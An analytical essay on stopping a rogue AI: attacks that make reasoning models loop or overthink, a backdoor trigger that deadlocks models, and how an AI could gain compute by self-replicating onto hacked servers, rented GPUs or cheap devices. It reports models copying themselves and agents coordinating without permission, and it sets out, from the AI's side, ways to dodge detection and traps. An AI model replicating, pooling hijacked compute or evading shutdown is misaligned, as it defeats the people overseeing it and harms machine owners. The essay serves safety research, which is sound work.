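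None of these prices would apply to an AI running on stolen compute, because it sells nothing. Its opponents would instead need some channel that the AI reads. Attacking a commercial service is simpler, but if its operator wants the AI stopped, the operator can shut the service down without any flood. A flood of requests would therefore be the natural choice only in the few cases where the AI accepts requests from outside and whoever runs the machines can't or won't turn them off.

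### A test

An experiment could settle whether a flood of requests slows an agent's own work. Researchers would give an agent a fixed set of long tasks on a closed group of servers that also answers outside requests, then raise the outside load in stages from zero to ten times capacity. At each stage they would record how many tasks the agent finishes per hour and which part of the system reaches its limit first.

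They would need to repeat the test with different protections: equal standing for all requests, priority for the agent's processor time, priority with reserved memory, and separate machines. Another run should flood the agent with messages that it has to read to do its job, because the other runs wouldn't test that weakness. Lu and colleagues came close when they doubled the number of coding sessions arriving at a server, but the extra sessions were the same kind of work as the ones they delayed. Each setting would also need several runs, since Huang and Liu found that matched pairs of runs didn't always end the same way.

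If the agent's output fell steadily when it had the same priority as outsiders, but stayed level once it had higher priority and reserved memory, a flood of ordinary requests would be largely ineffective against any AI that controls its own servers. If output still fell, we could tell from which part filled up first whether the cause was the network, the filter or something else the agent shared with outsiders. If output fell only in the run with messages, an attack would have to look like something the agent needs to read.

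## Whether a few endless or very hard tasks could do what a flood cannot

A flood depends on the number of requests, and an AI that puts its own work first can leave most of them waiting. A single endless task could keep the AI busy without a flood, as long as the AI treated it as its own work. Fiction has used this idea since at least the 1960s, and security researchers now study a milder version, in which a short input makes a language model work much longer than usual.

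### Questions without an answer

In "Wolf in the Fold", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, a hostile entity takes over the computer of the starship *Enterprise*. Spock, the science officer, orders the computer to calculate pi to its last digit. The calculation can't end because pi has no last digit, and it drives the entity out of the computer. In "I, Mudd", from the same year, the crew disable an android with a version of the paradox "I am lying", a sentence that is false if it is true and true if it is false.

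Spock's order works because he gives it as a compulsory directive, which the computer has to work on to the exclusion of everything else, not because the task is difficult. A real computer can calculate digits of pi all day while its owner reads email, because the operating system gives each program short turns on the processor. Anyone who could make a rogue AI drop all its other work could presumably also order it to stop. The entity in the episode also survives the order and moves into a human body, so the crew have to get rid of it another way.

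Turchin's "philosophical landmines", problems meant to halt an AI forever, would work only if the AI cared so much about the answer that it wouldn't act without one. A doubt about whether its own goal makes sense might have this effect, since the AI couldn't dismiss that as someone else's problem. But people act every day without settling such questions, and an AI could too.

An AI that did care about the answer might also try to get more compute to find it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. A task meant to stall an AI would do harm if it had this effect.

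### Stopping without knowing whether a task ends

An AI can't always tell in advance that a task is endless. Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to a proof that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a checker always gave the right verdict. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the verdict is "finishes" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The verdict is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

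The halting problem doesn't help anyone who wants to jam a machine, because the machine can stop any task that hasn't finished within a set time, such as ten seconds. It will sometimes stop a task that would have finished in eleven, but it will never get stuck. And although no checker can tell for every program whether it will finish, many endless programs are easy to recognise, including one that looks for the last digit of pi.

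A machine that limits its time on each task can still return to the hard ones. It could give a new task one second, then two, then four, starting from scratch each time. A task that needs 100 seconds would fail seven times and succeed on the eighth attempt, after 227 seconds in all. If the machine can save its progress, it wastes almost no time, and it can leave the longest tasks until no more important work is waiting.

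Unlike an endless task, a hard task with a definite end might produce a result the AI needs. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) that hard problems don't severely limit what an AI can achieve, partly because it can often approximate them or avoid them. For example, a delivery round with 20 stops has about 60 million billion possible routes, and the number grows very quickly as stops are added. But a delivery company doesn't need the shortest route. Simple methods find a good one in a fraction of a second, and the company could also split the round between two vans.

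His argument is weaker where only an exact answer will do, as with a password. Some websites already make each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before a page loads, to slow down automated scrapers, and an AI that needs the page has to solve the puzzle exactly. People could make these puzzles harder, but ordinary visitors' browsers would have to solve them too, and the AI would know what the extra computation was for and could decide whether the page was worth it.

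With a time limit in place, an endless task can occupy the AI only until the limit. Attackers would have to keep sending new ones, which would again be a flood, though of much larger tasks. Their size would depend on how much an input can increase the computation, which researchers have measured.

### Inputs that make a model reason too long

A language model stops writing when it produces a token that marks the end of its answer, or when the server cuts it off at a set number of tokens. A resource-consumption attack is an input designed to make the model do far more computation than a normal input of the same length requires, usually by delaying the end of the answer.

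This line of research began with *Sponge Examples*, in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2021) built inputs that increased the energy and time neural networks used. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) credit them with slowing a real translation service by up to 6,000 times. Reasoning models have since become an easier target for attackers, because the amount of reasoning they write varies widely from one question to the next.

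In their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking from unbounded drift. A model that overthinks stays on task and stops normally, but only after a lot of reasoning that adds little. Unbounded drift, unlike overthinking, resembles the order to calculate pi. The model loses track of its task, and its output may turn into a loop that continues until the server cuts it off. Loops tend to sustain themselves because repeating a passage makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

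Unanswerable questions have a modest effect on real models. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared ordinary school mathematics problems with versions that lacked a necessary fact. The average answer grew from 343 to 3,093 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and from 367 to 1,038 for OpenAI's o3. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash it shrank from 530 to 409, and none of the three models got stuck.

Researchers can do better than this by searching automatically for inputs that produce long answers. Four papers from 2026 did so with different kinds of access to the models:

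- Wang and colleagues' *Inducing Overthink* used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful inputs and varies them over several rounds. It needed only to send text and read the replies, and about 60 queries per model were enough.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RECUR*, needed the internal probabilities of open models to build their inputs, which they then also sent to closed models as plain text.
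- Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, had full access to three open models, and also tested a weaker version that didn't need it.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained one model to write inputs for others. Training relied on an open model's internals, but the finished inputs went to ten models as text, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on what counts as a normal question:

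| Attack | Model | Comparison questions | Normal answer (tokens, average) | Induced answer (tokens, average) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | DeepSeek-R1 | Competition mathematics | 355 | 8,817 | 25 times |
| Genetic algorithm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | School mathematics | 530 | 987 | 1.9 times |
| RECUR | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | School mathematics | 521 | 6,089 | 12 times |
| RECUR | OpenAI o1, high effort | School mathematics | 649 | 6,552 | 10 times |
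| Chatter Attack | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | School mathematics | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 times |
| Chatter Attack | QwQ-32B | School mathematics | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 times |
| ReasoningBomb | Qwen3-32B | Short factual questions | 1,394 | 19,698 | 14 times |
| ReasoningBomb | Qwen3-32B | Competition mathematics | 12,662 | 19,698 | 1.6 times |

The headline figures come from the cases most favourable to the attacker. The genetic algorithm's best result, 26.1 times, is based on the longest answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave to competition problems. The Chatter Attack's 31.5 times comes from the smallest of the three models it was tested on. The last two rows of the table show the same attack on the same model, and the increase falls from 14 times to 1.6 times when the normal questions are hard. Such an attack increases computation by a smaller factor when the AI's ordinary work already requires long reasoning.

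Endless loops are harder to produce than long answers. For RECUR, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer three open models into loops on 20 questions each, and succeeded in 20 of the 60 attempts. The inputs they produced worked best when the model always chose its most probable next token. When it chose with some randomness, as models in commercial services usually do, the 14-billion-weight model's average reasoning dropped from 6,089 tokens to about 1,400. A random choice can presumably break a loop that the model would otherwise repeat exactly.

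The most reliable trap requires altering the model itself, and nobody is likely to have that access to an AI that has already escaped. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, altered four open models so that a secret trigger made them reason without end. Every triggered run reached the limit of 4,000 tokens, and nearly all reached the limit when the researchers raised it to 20,000. The attack failed when they tried to get the same effect from ordinary text without tampering with the model. A developer could build in such a trigger before release, as a kind of hidden off switch, but would have to keep it secret from everyone who might misuse it and from the AI itself.

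### What longer answers do to a server

If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens and attackers can induce answers of 20,000, they can use up the machine's capacity with one-twentieth as many requests as they would need with normal answers. A limit of 4,000 tokens per answer raises that fraction to one-quarter.

Counting tokens understates the effect when memory is the bottleneck. The memory formula from Nie and colleagues makes the gain grow roughly with the square of the answer's length. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a normal answer of 1,000, it gives:

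| Longest answer the server allows | Gain in tokens | Gain in memory use |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 4 times | 14 times |
| 8,000 tokens | 8 times | 55 times |
| 20,000 tokens | 20 times | about 340 times |

By this estimate, the older A100 chip they tested could finish nearly six normal answers per second, but only about one 20,000-token answer per minute.

The RECUR tests are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues filled the memory of one A100 GPU with as many simultaneous requests as it would hold. With the smallest of their three models, it held 467 ordinary questions but only 58 attack inputs, and total output fell from 7,327 tokens per second to 676. The other two models lost 87% and 89% of their output. Each request still ran at a similar speed (about 12 tokens per second, compared with 16, for the smallest model), so most of the loss came from running fewer requests at once.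 The attack inputs themselves, which were about 1,000 tokens long, took up some of the extra memory.

Every request in that simulation was hostile. Liu and colleagues mixed hostile requests with ordinary ones and varied the limit on answer length. When one request in ten was hostile, the hostile requests used 64.3% of the computing time under a limit of 32,000 tokens and 27.4% under a limit of 4,000. These shares imply that a hostile request took about 16 times as much processing as an ordinary one under the higher limit and 3.4 times as much under the lower. Their simulated server handled one request at a time, so the test doesn't include the added memory effect of batching.

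Miao and colleagues ran a small model on a real serving program, again with one hostile request in ten. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, but the wait for a first token rose only from 22 milliseconds to 40, and the attack filled 17% of the cache memory. A user would hardly have noticed the attack, although the same mixture could have filled the cache at a higher request rate.

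Whether long answers save attackers money depends on how the service charges. If attackers pay for each token of output, a long answer costs them as much as the same number of tokens in short ones. Long answers help them most on free accounts and flat subscriptions that limit the number of answers. With answers of 20,000 tokens instead of 500, using half the capacity of the large service imagined earlier would take 10.8 million free accounts, down from 432 million. A daily limit on tokens instead of answers would remove this advantage.

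Liu and colleagues also report a larger ratio: prompts of 60 tokens produced about 17,000 tokens of output on average, nearly 290 times their own length. This ratio is the right comparison for an attacker who pays only to send text. It is less useful for judging the attack's advantage over an ordinary flood, because a short factual question can also produce more than a thousand tokens.

### Defences and their cost to hard questions

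A limit on the length of each answer is the simplest defence and among the most effective. In the service that Miao and colleagues ran, a limit of 8,192 tokens cut the average number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 6.2, which was still nearly three times the normal level. A second model that looked for excessive reasoning did equally well, and a detector for repetitive output cut the number to 9.1. Rate limits on individual users barely helped, and blocking network addresses stopped helping when the attackers changed theirs.

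A low token limit would also cut off answers to legitimate hard questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B used an average of 12,662 tokens on competition mathematics problems, so a limit of 4,000 would stop it before it answered most of them. They therefore consider low limits impractical for reasoning models and think that services often allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the range in which the attacks do the most damage.

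Detecting the trap early would avoid this choice, but it is difficult. Liu and colleagues used a filter for unnatural text and a language model that judged each prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the answer. Together these caught every input from two older attacks, but only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's. The judge couldn't easily distinguish a trap from a hard problem, and a model's first 2,000 tokens of reasoning may look much the same for both.

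Asking the model to be brief only partly works. On school mathematics, two such instructions cut the Chatter Attack's answers from about 13,300 tokens to 7,800 and 5,100, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 25% and 35% respectively. Miao and colleagues measured this on attacked questions, so the results don't show how the instructions would affect ordinary users. Without a defence, the attack had already lowered accuracy from 99% to 70%. On harder problems it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many answers reached the token limit before the model gave a result.

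A public service has to set one token limit for strangers whose problems it knows little about. An agent that controls its own servers knows which problems matter to it, so it could allow 100,000 tokens for a step that its plan depends on and 2,000 for a message from someone it has never dealt with. Defences that are impractical for a company may therefore be easy for a rogue AI to use.

### From these models to a powerful AI

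An attacker would probably reach a powerful agent through material that it chooses to read. Some attacks in the survey by Zhang and colleagues hide distracting problems in documents that a model retrieves while working. The agent would then treat the distraction as part of its own task, so prioritizing its own work wouldn't protect it.

The damage would depend on how many traps the agent met and how long it spent on each. Suppose an agent normally spends 1,000 tokens on a document and gives up after 20,000. If one document in a hundred contains a trap, its average rises to 1,190 tokens, a slowdown of 19%. If one in ten does, the average is 2,900, and reading takes almost three times as long. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, traps in one document in ten would slow it by only 30%. To slow the agent seriously, attackers would have to place traps in a large share of what it reads, and other people's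 AI systems would read them too.

**Whether newer models are harder to trap** is uncertain. A more capable model should be better at noticing that a problem lacks a necessary fact. But developers also let newer models reason for longer, so a successful trap can use more computation. Zhang and colleagues observe that most studies compare models of different sizes within one family, not successive generations.

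The results so far show no clear trend with model age. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the genetic algorithm on easy problems, but its average answer on competition problems grew from 2,889 tokens to 12,147. Among the ten models in the ReasoningBomb tests, the average induced answer ranged from 2,689 tokens for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2, though both models date from the second half of 2025. The effort setting may matter as much as age. RECUR's inputs made o1 reason for 3,434 tokens at medium effort and 6,552 at high effort. Developers have already replaced all the commercial models in these papers, so the results are weak evidence about current models and even weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

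An agent's ability to notice wasted effort may matter more than its ability to recognise a trap at the start. Present agents are unreliable at noticing wasted effort. Wang and colleagues' *Inducing Overthink* cites a study of software tasks in which some agents kept reasoning about what might happen instead of trying something and looking at the result. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that started background processes with no condition for ending them. They also describe an attack that made agents do extra work for someone else while their output still looked normal.

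But the program around the agent's model can stop an endless task even if the model doesn't recognize the problem. A counter that ends a step after a set number of tokens takes almost no computation and requires no understanding of the task. The program can then restart from its log without the document that caused the trouble. The Deadlock researchers, Zhang and colleagues, object that checking every step for repetition would slow down all queries, and that a cleverer attack could avoid obvious repetition. These are fair objections to repetition detectors, but they don't apply to a fixed token limit. A dangerously capable AI, or the people who first built the program around it, would very likely have included such a limit, since ordinary bugs also cause endless loops.

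**Whether one trapped copy affects the others** depends on what they share. If an AI runs a thousand copies on separate machines, trapping one removes a thousandth of its capacity. Copies on the same chip share its memory, so a trapped one leaves less room for the others. On the A100 chip that Nie and colleagues tested, six or seven conversations of 20,000 tokens would fill the cache.

An input that traps one copy of an AI also has a good chance of trapping other copies with the same weights, and even different models are often vulnerable to the same input. When Wang, Cao and colleagues developed inputs on a small open model and sent them to four larger ones, the average length of answers to simple arithmetic problems grew by 2.3 to 8.1 times. A trap on a page that every copy has to read could therefore slow them all at once. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which agents waste their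 compute passing a self-copying message to one another. But the first copy to give up on a page could use the same communication channels to warn the others to skip it.

### Measuring the delay in an agent

None of these attacks has been tested against an agent with a long plan, its own servers and a program that monitors its progress. Researchers could run such a test on a closed network by giving an agent several days' worth of tasks that require it to read a fixed collection of documents. They would put known traps in 0%, 1%, 10% and then 50% of the documents, and count how many tasks the agent completed per day at each level.

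The researchers should repeat the test with at least three generations of one model family at the same effort setting, because models from different companies differ in too many other ways. Each model would need runs with no limit on a step, with a fixed limit, and with freedom to set its own limits. Another set of runs would use ten copies, first working separately and then able to send each other warnings. The tests should also include genuine problems of the same length as the traps, and the researchers should record how many of these the agent abandons.

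If a fixed limit kept the delay small without making the agent give up on many genuine problems, endless tasks would pose little threat to any AI that used one. If newer models lost less time even with no limit, the models themselves would be providing the defence, and attackers could expect it to improve. The most useful result for people trying to stop a rogue AI would be a large delay that persisted when the agent set its own limits and its copies could warn each other. That would mean the agent couldn't tell the traps from work it needed to do.

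## Whether the AI could add another system's computing power

Floods and traps both work by using up the AI's limited capacity, so an AI that could increase its capacity during an attack might outlast either. One way to do this is to pool, or combine, the compute of two or more systems so that work can run on any of them. How much pooling helps depends on how much spare capacity the other systems have and how soon the AI can start using it.

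### What pooling does to a queue

Suppose a machine finishes 100 tasks per second and receives 150. Its backlog grows by 50 a second and reaches 180,000 after an hour. Now join it to an equal machine that has nothing to do. If we treat the pair as one machine of twice the speed, the formula for the simple queue gives an average time per task of

W = 1/(200 − 150) = 0.02 seconds

This is slightly too favourable, because each task still runs on one machine and gets no faster. The average time is about 0.023 seconds if two separate machines share a single queue, and 0.04 seconds if tasks are divided between them at random and each machine keeps its own queue. All of these times are far better than a backlog that never stops growing, and attackers now have to send more than 200 tasks per second, instead of 100, to cause one.

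But the second machine helps only as far as it has capacity to spare:

| The second machine's own load (tasks per second) | Total arriving at the pool | Result with a capacity of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.02 seconds per task |
| 40 | 190 | 0.1 seconds per task |
| 90 | 240 | backlog grows by 40 a second |
| 150 (attackers flood both machines) | 300 | backlog grows by 100 a second |

The pool keeps up only if the second machine's own load is below 50 tasks per second. Even then, the second machine's owner gets slower results. At a load of 40 tasks per second, the machine would take 0.017 seconds per task working alone, but about six times as long in the pool.

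Busy machines can still protect one another by pooling their capacity if attackers can reach only one of them. Suppose ten machines can each finish 100 tasks per second and each have 80 of their own to do. A flood of 21 tasks per second would overload any one of them alone, but the pool has room for 200. However, a flood of 210 would overload all ten pooled machines instead of only the machine it hit. An AI might therefore keep some machines out of the pool as a reserve.

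An AI that controls its servers and puts its own work first can survive a flood of strangers' requests without another system's computing power. The added power matters more when the extra load is work the AI can't safely ignore, such as messages it has to read. A machine at another site could also help if attackers have filled the AI's internet connection, because they would have to find and fill that machine's separate connection too.

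### Whole copies and split models

An AI can use a second machine by running another complete copy of its model there or by splitting one copy across both machines. A complete copy takes time to install but needs little communication afterwards. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), takes up about 119 gigabytes, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Sending that much data takes about 16 minutes at 1,000 megabits per second and more than two and a half hours at 100. Once the copy is running, the AI only has to send it tasks. A 32,000-token task is about 128 kilobytes of text, which takes about a hundredth of a second to send even at the slower speed.

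A pool of copies can take on new tasks more easily than it can take over conversations already under way. For the 70-billion-weight model described above, the key-value cache of a 32,000-token conversation is almost 10 GiB, which would take 14 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. The AI would probably do better to send the text and have the new machine recompute the cache.

An AI would have to split its model if no single machine within reach could hold it. Over the internet, the usual method gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next, and every new token has to make the whole trip. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, give the time for each transfer as

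T = λ + B × d / S

where λ is the delay of the link, B the number of conversations in the batch, d the data per conversation, and S the bandwidth.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of a model's inference time goes to transferring data when the model is divided among machines. They split LLaMA-30B, an older model, among three consumer GPUs and ran 32 short conversations at once, which required sending 416 kilobytes between machines for each step. In a data centre with links of 45 gigabits per second, transfers took up 17.8% of the inference time. When the GPUs were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with links of 331 and 76.5 megabits per second, transfers took up 56.6%.

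The researchers also slowed the data centre's network to imitate a poor home connection. At 20 megabits per second, their program BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as many as an earlier program called Petals. But the 32 conversations shared those tokens, so each received about two per second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about eight minutes. Chen and colleagues intend the system for jobs such as working through large sets of documents, where nobody is waiting for a reply. A rogue AI could also use it for such jobs, but would have trouble reacting quickly to an attack.

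Adding machines can make a split model slower. At 20 megabits per second, Chen and colleagues moved the cache into ordinary computer memory, which let them run the model on two GPUs instead of three. Output rose by 21.6% because data crossed the network fewer times. BloomBee also leaves out any machine whose chip or connection is too slow. *Parallax* (2025), which describes a similar system for volunteers' GPUs, names mixed hardware, limited bandwidth and machines that come and go as the central difficulty. An AI that seized a thousand weak devices might therefore gain much less capacity than their chips have in total.

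Training over ordinary links is harder still. When several machines train one model, they normally combine their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 30 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 60 gigabytes, which takes 80 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Developers can reduce this delay by compressing the changes or exchanging them less often. An AI under attack mainly needs to keep running, though slow training would matter more in a contest that lasted months.

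### Links and rentals

The easiest way for an AI to gain capacity is for the owner of another system to permit it. Permission to start programs is much more useful than a data link like the one between Colossus and Guardian, which doesn't by itself let one computer run its programs on the other. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-weight model had direct access to a second machine and installed a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. They also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which gave models access to a group of machines and put the models under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate, which suggests that an overloaded AI might add copies of itself without any hostile plan.

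Renting can add far more computing power. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with SpaceX to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre unrelated to the film's computer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts the capacity at over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, all due within the month. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and mentions capacity at a newer site, Colossus II.

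An addition of that size would make an attack harder, but how much harder depends on what limits the attackers. By the earlier estimate, one home connection could carry enough prompts to occupy about 1,150 older A100 chips. If the GPUs at Colossus 1 were no faster than that, about 190 such connections could occupy all of them, provided the service accepted every prompt. Faster chips would raise the number of connections needed, but a modest botnet could still supply the traffic. Extra capacity would protect much better against attackers who have to pay for each answer or open an account for every few requests.

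The deal also depended on SpaceX having spare capacity. According to Axios, SpaceX could rent out all of Colossus 1 because xAI, the AI company it had acquired, would run on Colossus 2. Anthropic needed the machines because its revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annualized rate in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold. The trade publication Capacity lists Anthropic's other agreements, including nearly a gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026 and five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027. So even a company that can spend billions may wait months for a large amount of computing power.

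Small rentals are cheap by comparison. Air and colleagues estimate that two H100s, enough to run the 122-billion-weight Qwen model, cost $5 to $8 an hour from a cloud provider. A hundred such pairs would cost $500 to $800 an hour. An AI would need money and an account to rent them, and it might have to pass an identity check.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of these skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in the set. On those 11, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

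AISI nevertheless judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row unnoticed. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing a copy on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in practice or would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting this spontaneously.

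The government published these results in December 2025, as *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) records, and newer tests have joined the steps together. Air and colleagues, most of them from the safety group Palisade Research, instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI there. The commercial models improved quickly:

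| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. The older models mostly failed after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Most of the improvement was therefore in installing and running the copy, one of the skills AISI had found weak in 2025.

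The commercial models installed the open-weight Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. A rogue AI in the same position would gain the help of a less capable model, which could do some of its work but perhaps not the hardest parts.

Open-weight models can copy themselves in full. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single A100, did so in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started it on a machine in Canada, and it spread through prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help. Once installed, each copy could run without the machine it came from.

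The main objection is that the targets were too easy. Each had one simple weakness and none of the monitoring a company would normally use, and the researchers told the model where to find the weakness. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly". He also expects that sending 100 gigabytes after every break-in would expose the AI. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on servers that run AI models, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Their reply is fair for AI companies but weaker for an ordinary office.

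Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck is finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that a model can both reach and break into. Few servers on the public internet have GPUs with enough memory. This bottleneck matters more for an overload than the exact success rates, because an AI can't use the computing power of servers it can't find.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments that partly avoid this bottleneck by using cheap household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps separately but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models completed it in tests that left out some security steps. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic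 also ran one small Google model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, so all 15 cost about $825.

But a model spread over 15 boxes is fragile. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all 15 would be online together only 46% of the time. The software would have to keep replacing missing boxes or store some layers on more than one box, and either would use up capacity.

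Mediafax describes another Anthropic test, in which one model directed the spread of a second model through a virtual network. The second model reached all eight available nodes in four of five runs. Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to The Straits Times, however, the company expects such systems to spread slowly. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions is not a major threat in itself. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the scenario is possible and worth studying, but that its probability is unknown.

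Spreading slowly to other devices would do little to help an AI survive an overload lasting a few hours. It could help a great deal if the AI had been gathering devices for months beforehand, because the AI would then have more computing power when the overload began, and its opponents might not know where all of it was.

### Another AI as a partner

A second AI might willingly lend its computing power, but there is little real evidence on this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated without permission during a security evaluation, the evaluation group METR reported in August. The agents combined their efforts and shared messages, but they did not pool their chips.

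Current models don't automatically treat a copy as themselves, even though copies of the same model might seem the most natural partners. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), unmodified models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. When an extra copy brought no benefit to the task, they approved copying their own deployment 15% of the time and an unrelated one 0% of the time.

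Telling a model what it is could change this considerably. When the researchers gave models a self-conception based on their weights, but no goal about replication, approval rose to 53% for copying their own deployment and 29% for copying an unrelated one. Approving a copy is still much easier than giving up compute that a model needs for its own work, so the result is only weak evidence of how much help an AI would get during an attack.

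A partner with different goals would have a good reason to limit its help. In the earlier table, joining the pool made delays six times as long for a machine with a load of 40 tasks per second. The machine could avoid most of the delay by doing its own tasks first and lending only its spare capacity, but it would then withdraw its help whenever it became busy. The partner might also refuse because joining would make it a target, or report the request to its operators. The AI under attack couldn't rely on the partner's capacity unless it controlled the partner or could offer something in return.

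### What could keep the pool small

Cutting network links works best against a pool that has to communicate constantly. Disconnecting one machine in a split model stops every conversation that passes through it until another machine takes over its layers. Separate copies are harder to stop this way. Cutting the link between two copies prevents them from sharing tasks, so a flood aimed at one would overload it again, but the other could keep running. Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* quotes the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li, who points out that a system spread over many devices may have no single place to shut it down. People therefore gain most by cutting links before the AI finishes copying its weights. In Air and colleagues' tests, that would have left them less than an hour.

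**Scarce chips** also limit the pool, especially for a very large model that has to run on many closely connected GPUs. Anthropic's shortage is good evidence that large blocks are hard to find at short notice. Small amounts are easier to find, since Chen and colleagues note that cloud data centres often contain pockets of underused GPUs. These pockets could hold many copies of a small model, but would not suit a large one that needs fast links between its chips. Scarcity also protects less against an AI willing to stop other people's work. If it took over a busy machine and deleted the tasks running there, it would add the machine's whole capacity to the pool, though the owner would probably notice.

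**Payment and identity checks** let a cloud provider refuse a customer, trace one, or close an account once it learns what the customer is doing. But AISI's results suggest that models are already fairly good at passing simplified versions of these checks, and a person could pass the checks on an AI's behalf. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also worries about AIs that steal API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to identify itself. A stolen key would let an AI run up charges on someone else's account until the owner noticed.

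Electricity use could reveal a large addition. Colossus 1 needs 300 megawatts for its 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, a secret site with 10,000 GPUs would draw about 14 megawatts, and the power company supplying it would probably ask about it. The AI could avoid attention by spreading its work over machines that already run all day. A server with eight GPUs would draw about 11 kilowatts, and in a busy data centre only its owner might notice a change. Unusual GPU activity would be a better warning than electricity use, and Air and colleagues list it among the signs that could expose a self-replicating agent.

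All these obstacles work better if they are in place before an attack. Controls on who can buy advanced chips, for example, can't remove machines an AI has already taken over.

### How quickly the pool could grow

Whether pooling defeats an overload depends on timing as much as on size. If a second machine joins after an hour in the opening example, the first has a backlog of 180,000 tasks. The pair has 50 tasks per second of spare capacity, so it needs another hour to catch up. The evidence so far suggests very different speeds for the different ways of adding compute:

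| Way of adding capacity | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compatible servers within one company | under two hours | OpenAI's February 2026 overload, which engineers resolved in about 105 minutes |
| Copying a model by breaking into a server | 30 to 60 minutes per copy | Air and colleagues' tests on weak, known targets |
| Leasing an existing data centre | weeks | Anthropic's agreement for Colossus 1, not counting negotiations |
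| Waiting for new large-scale capacity | months to years | Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom |

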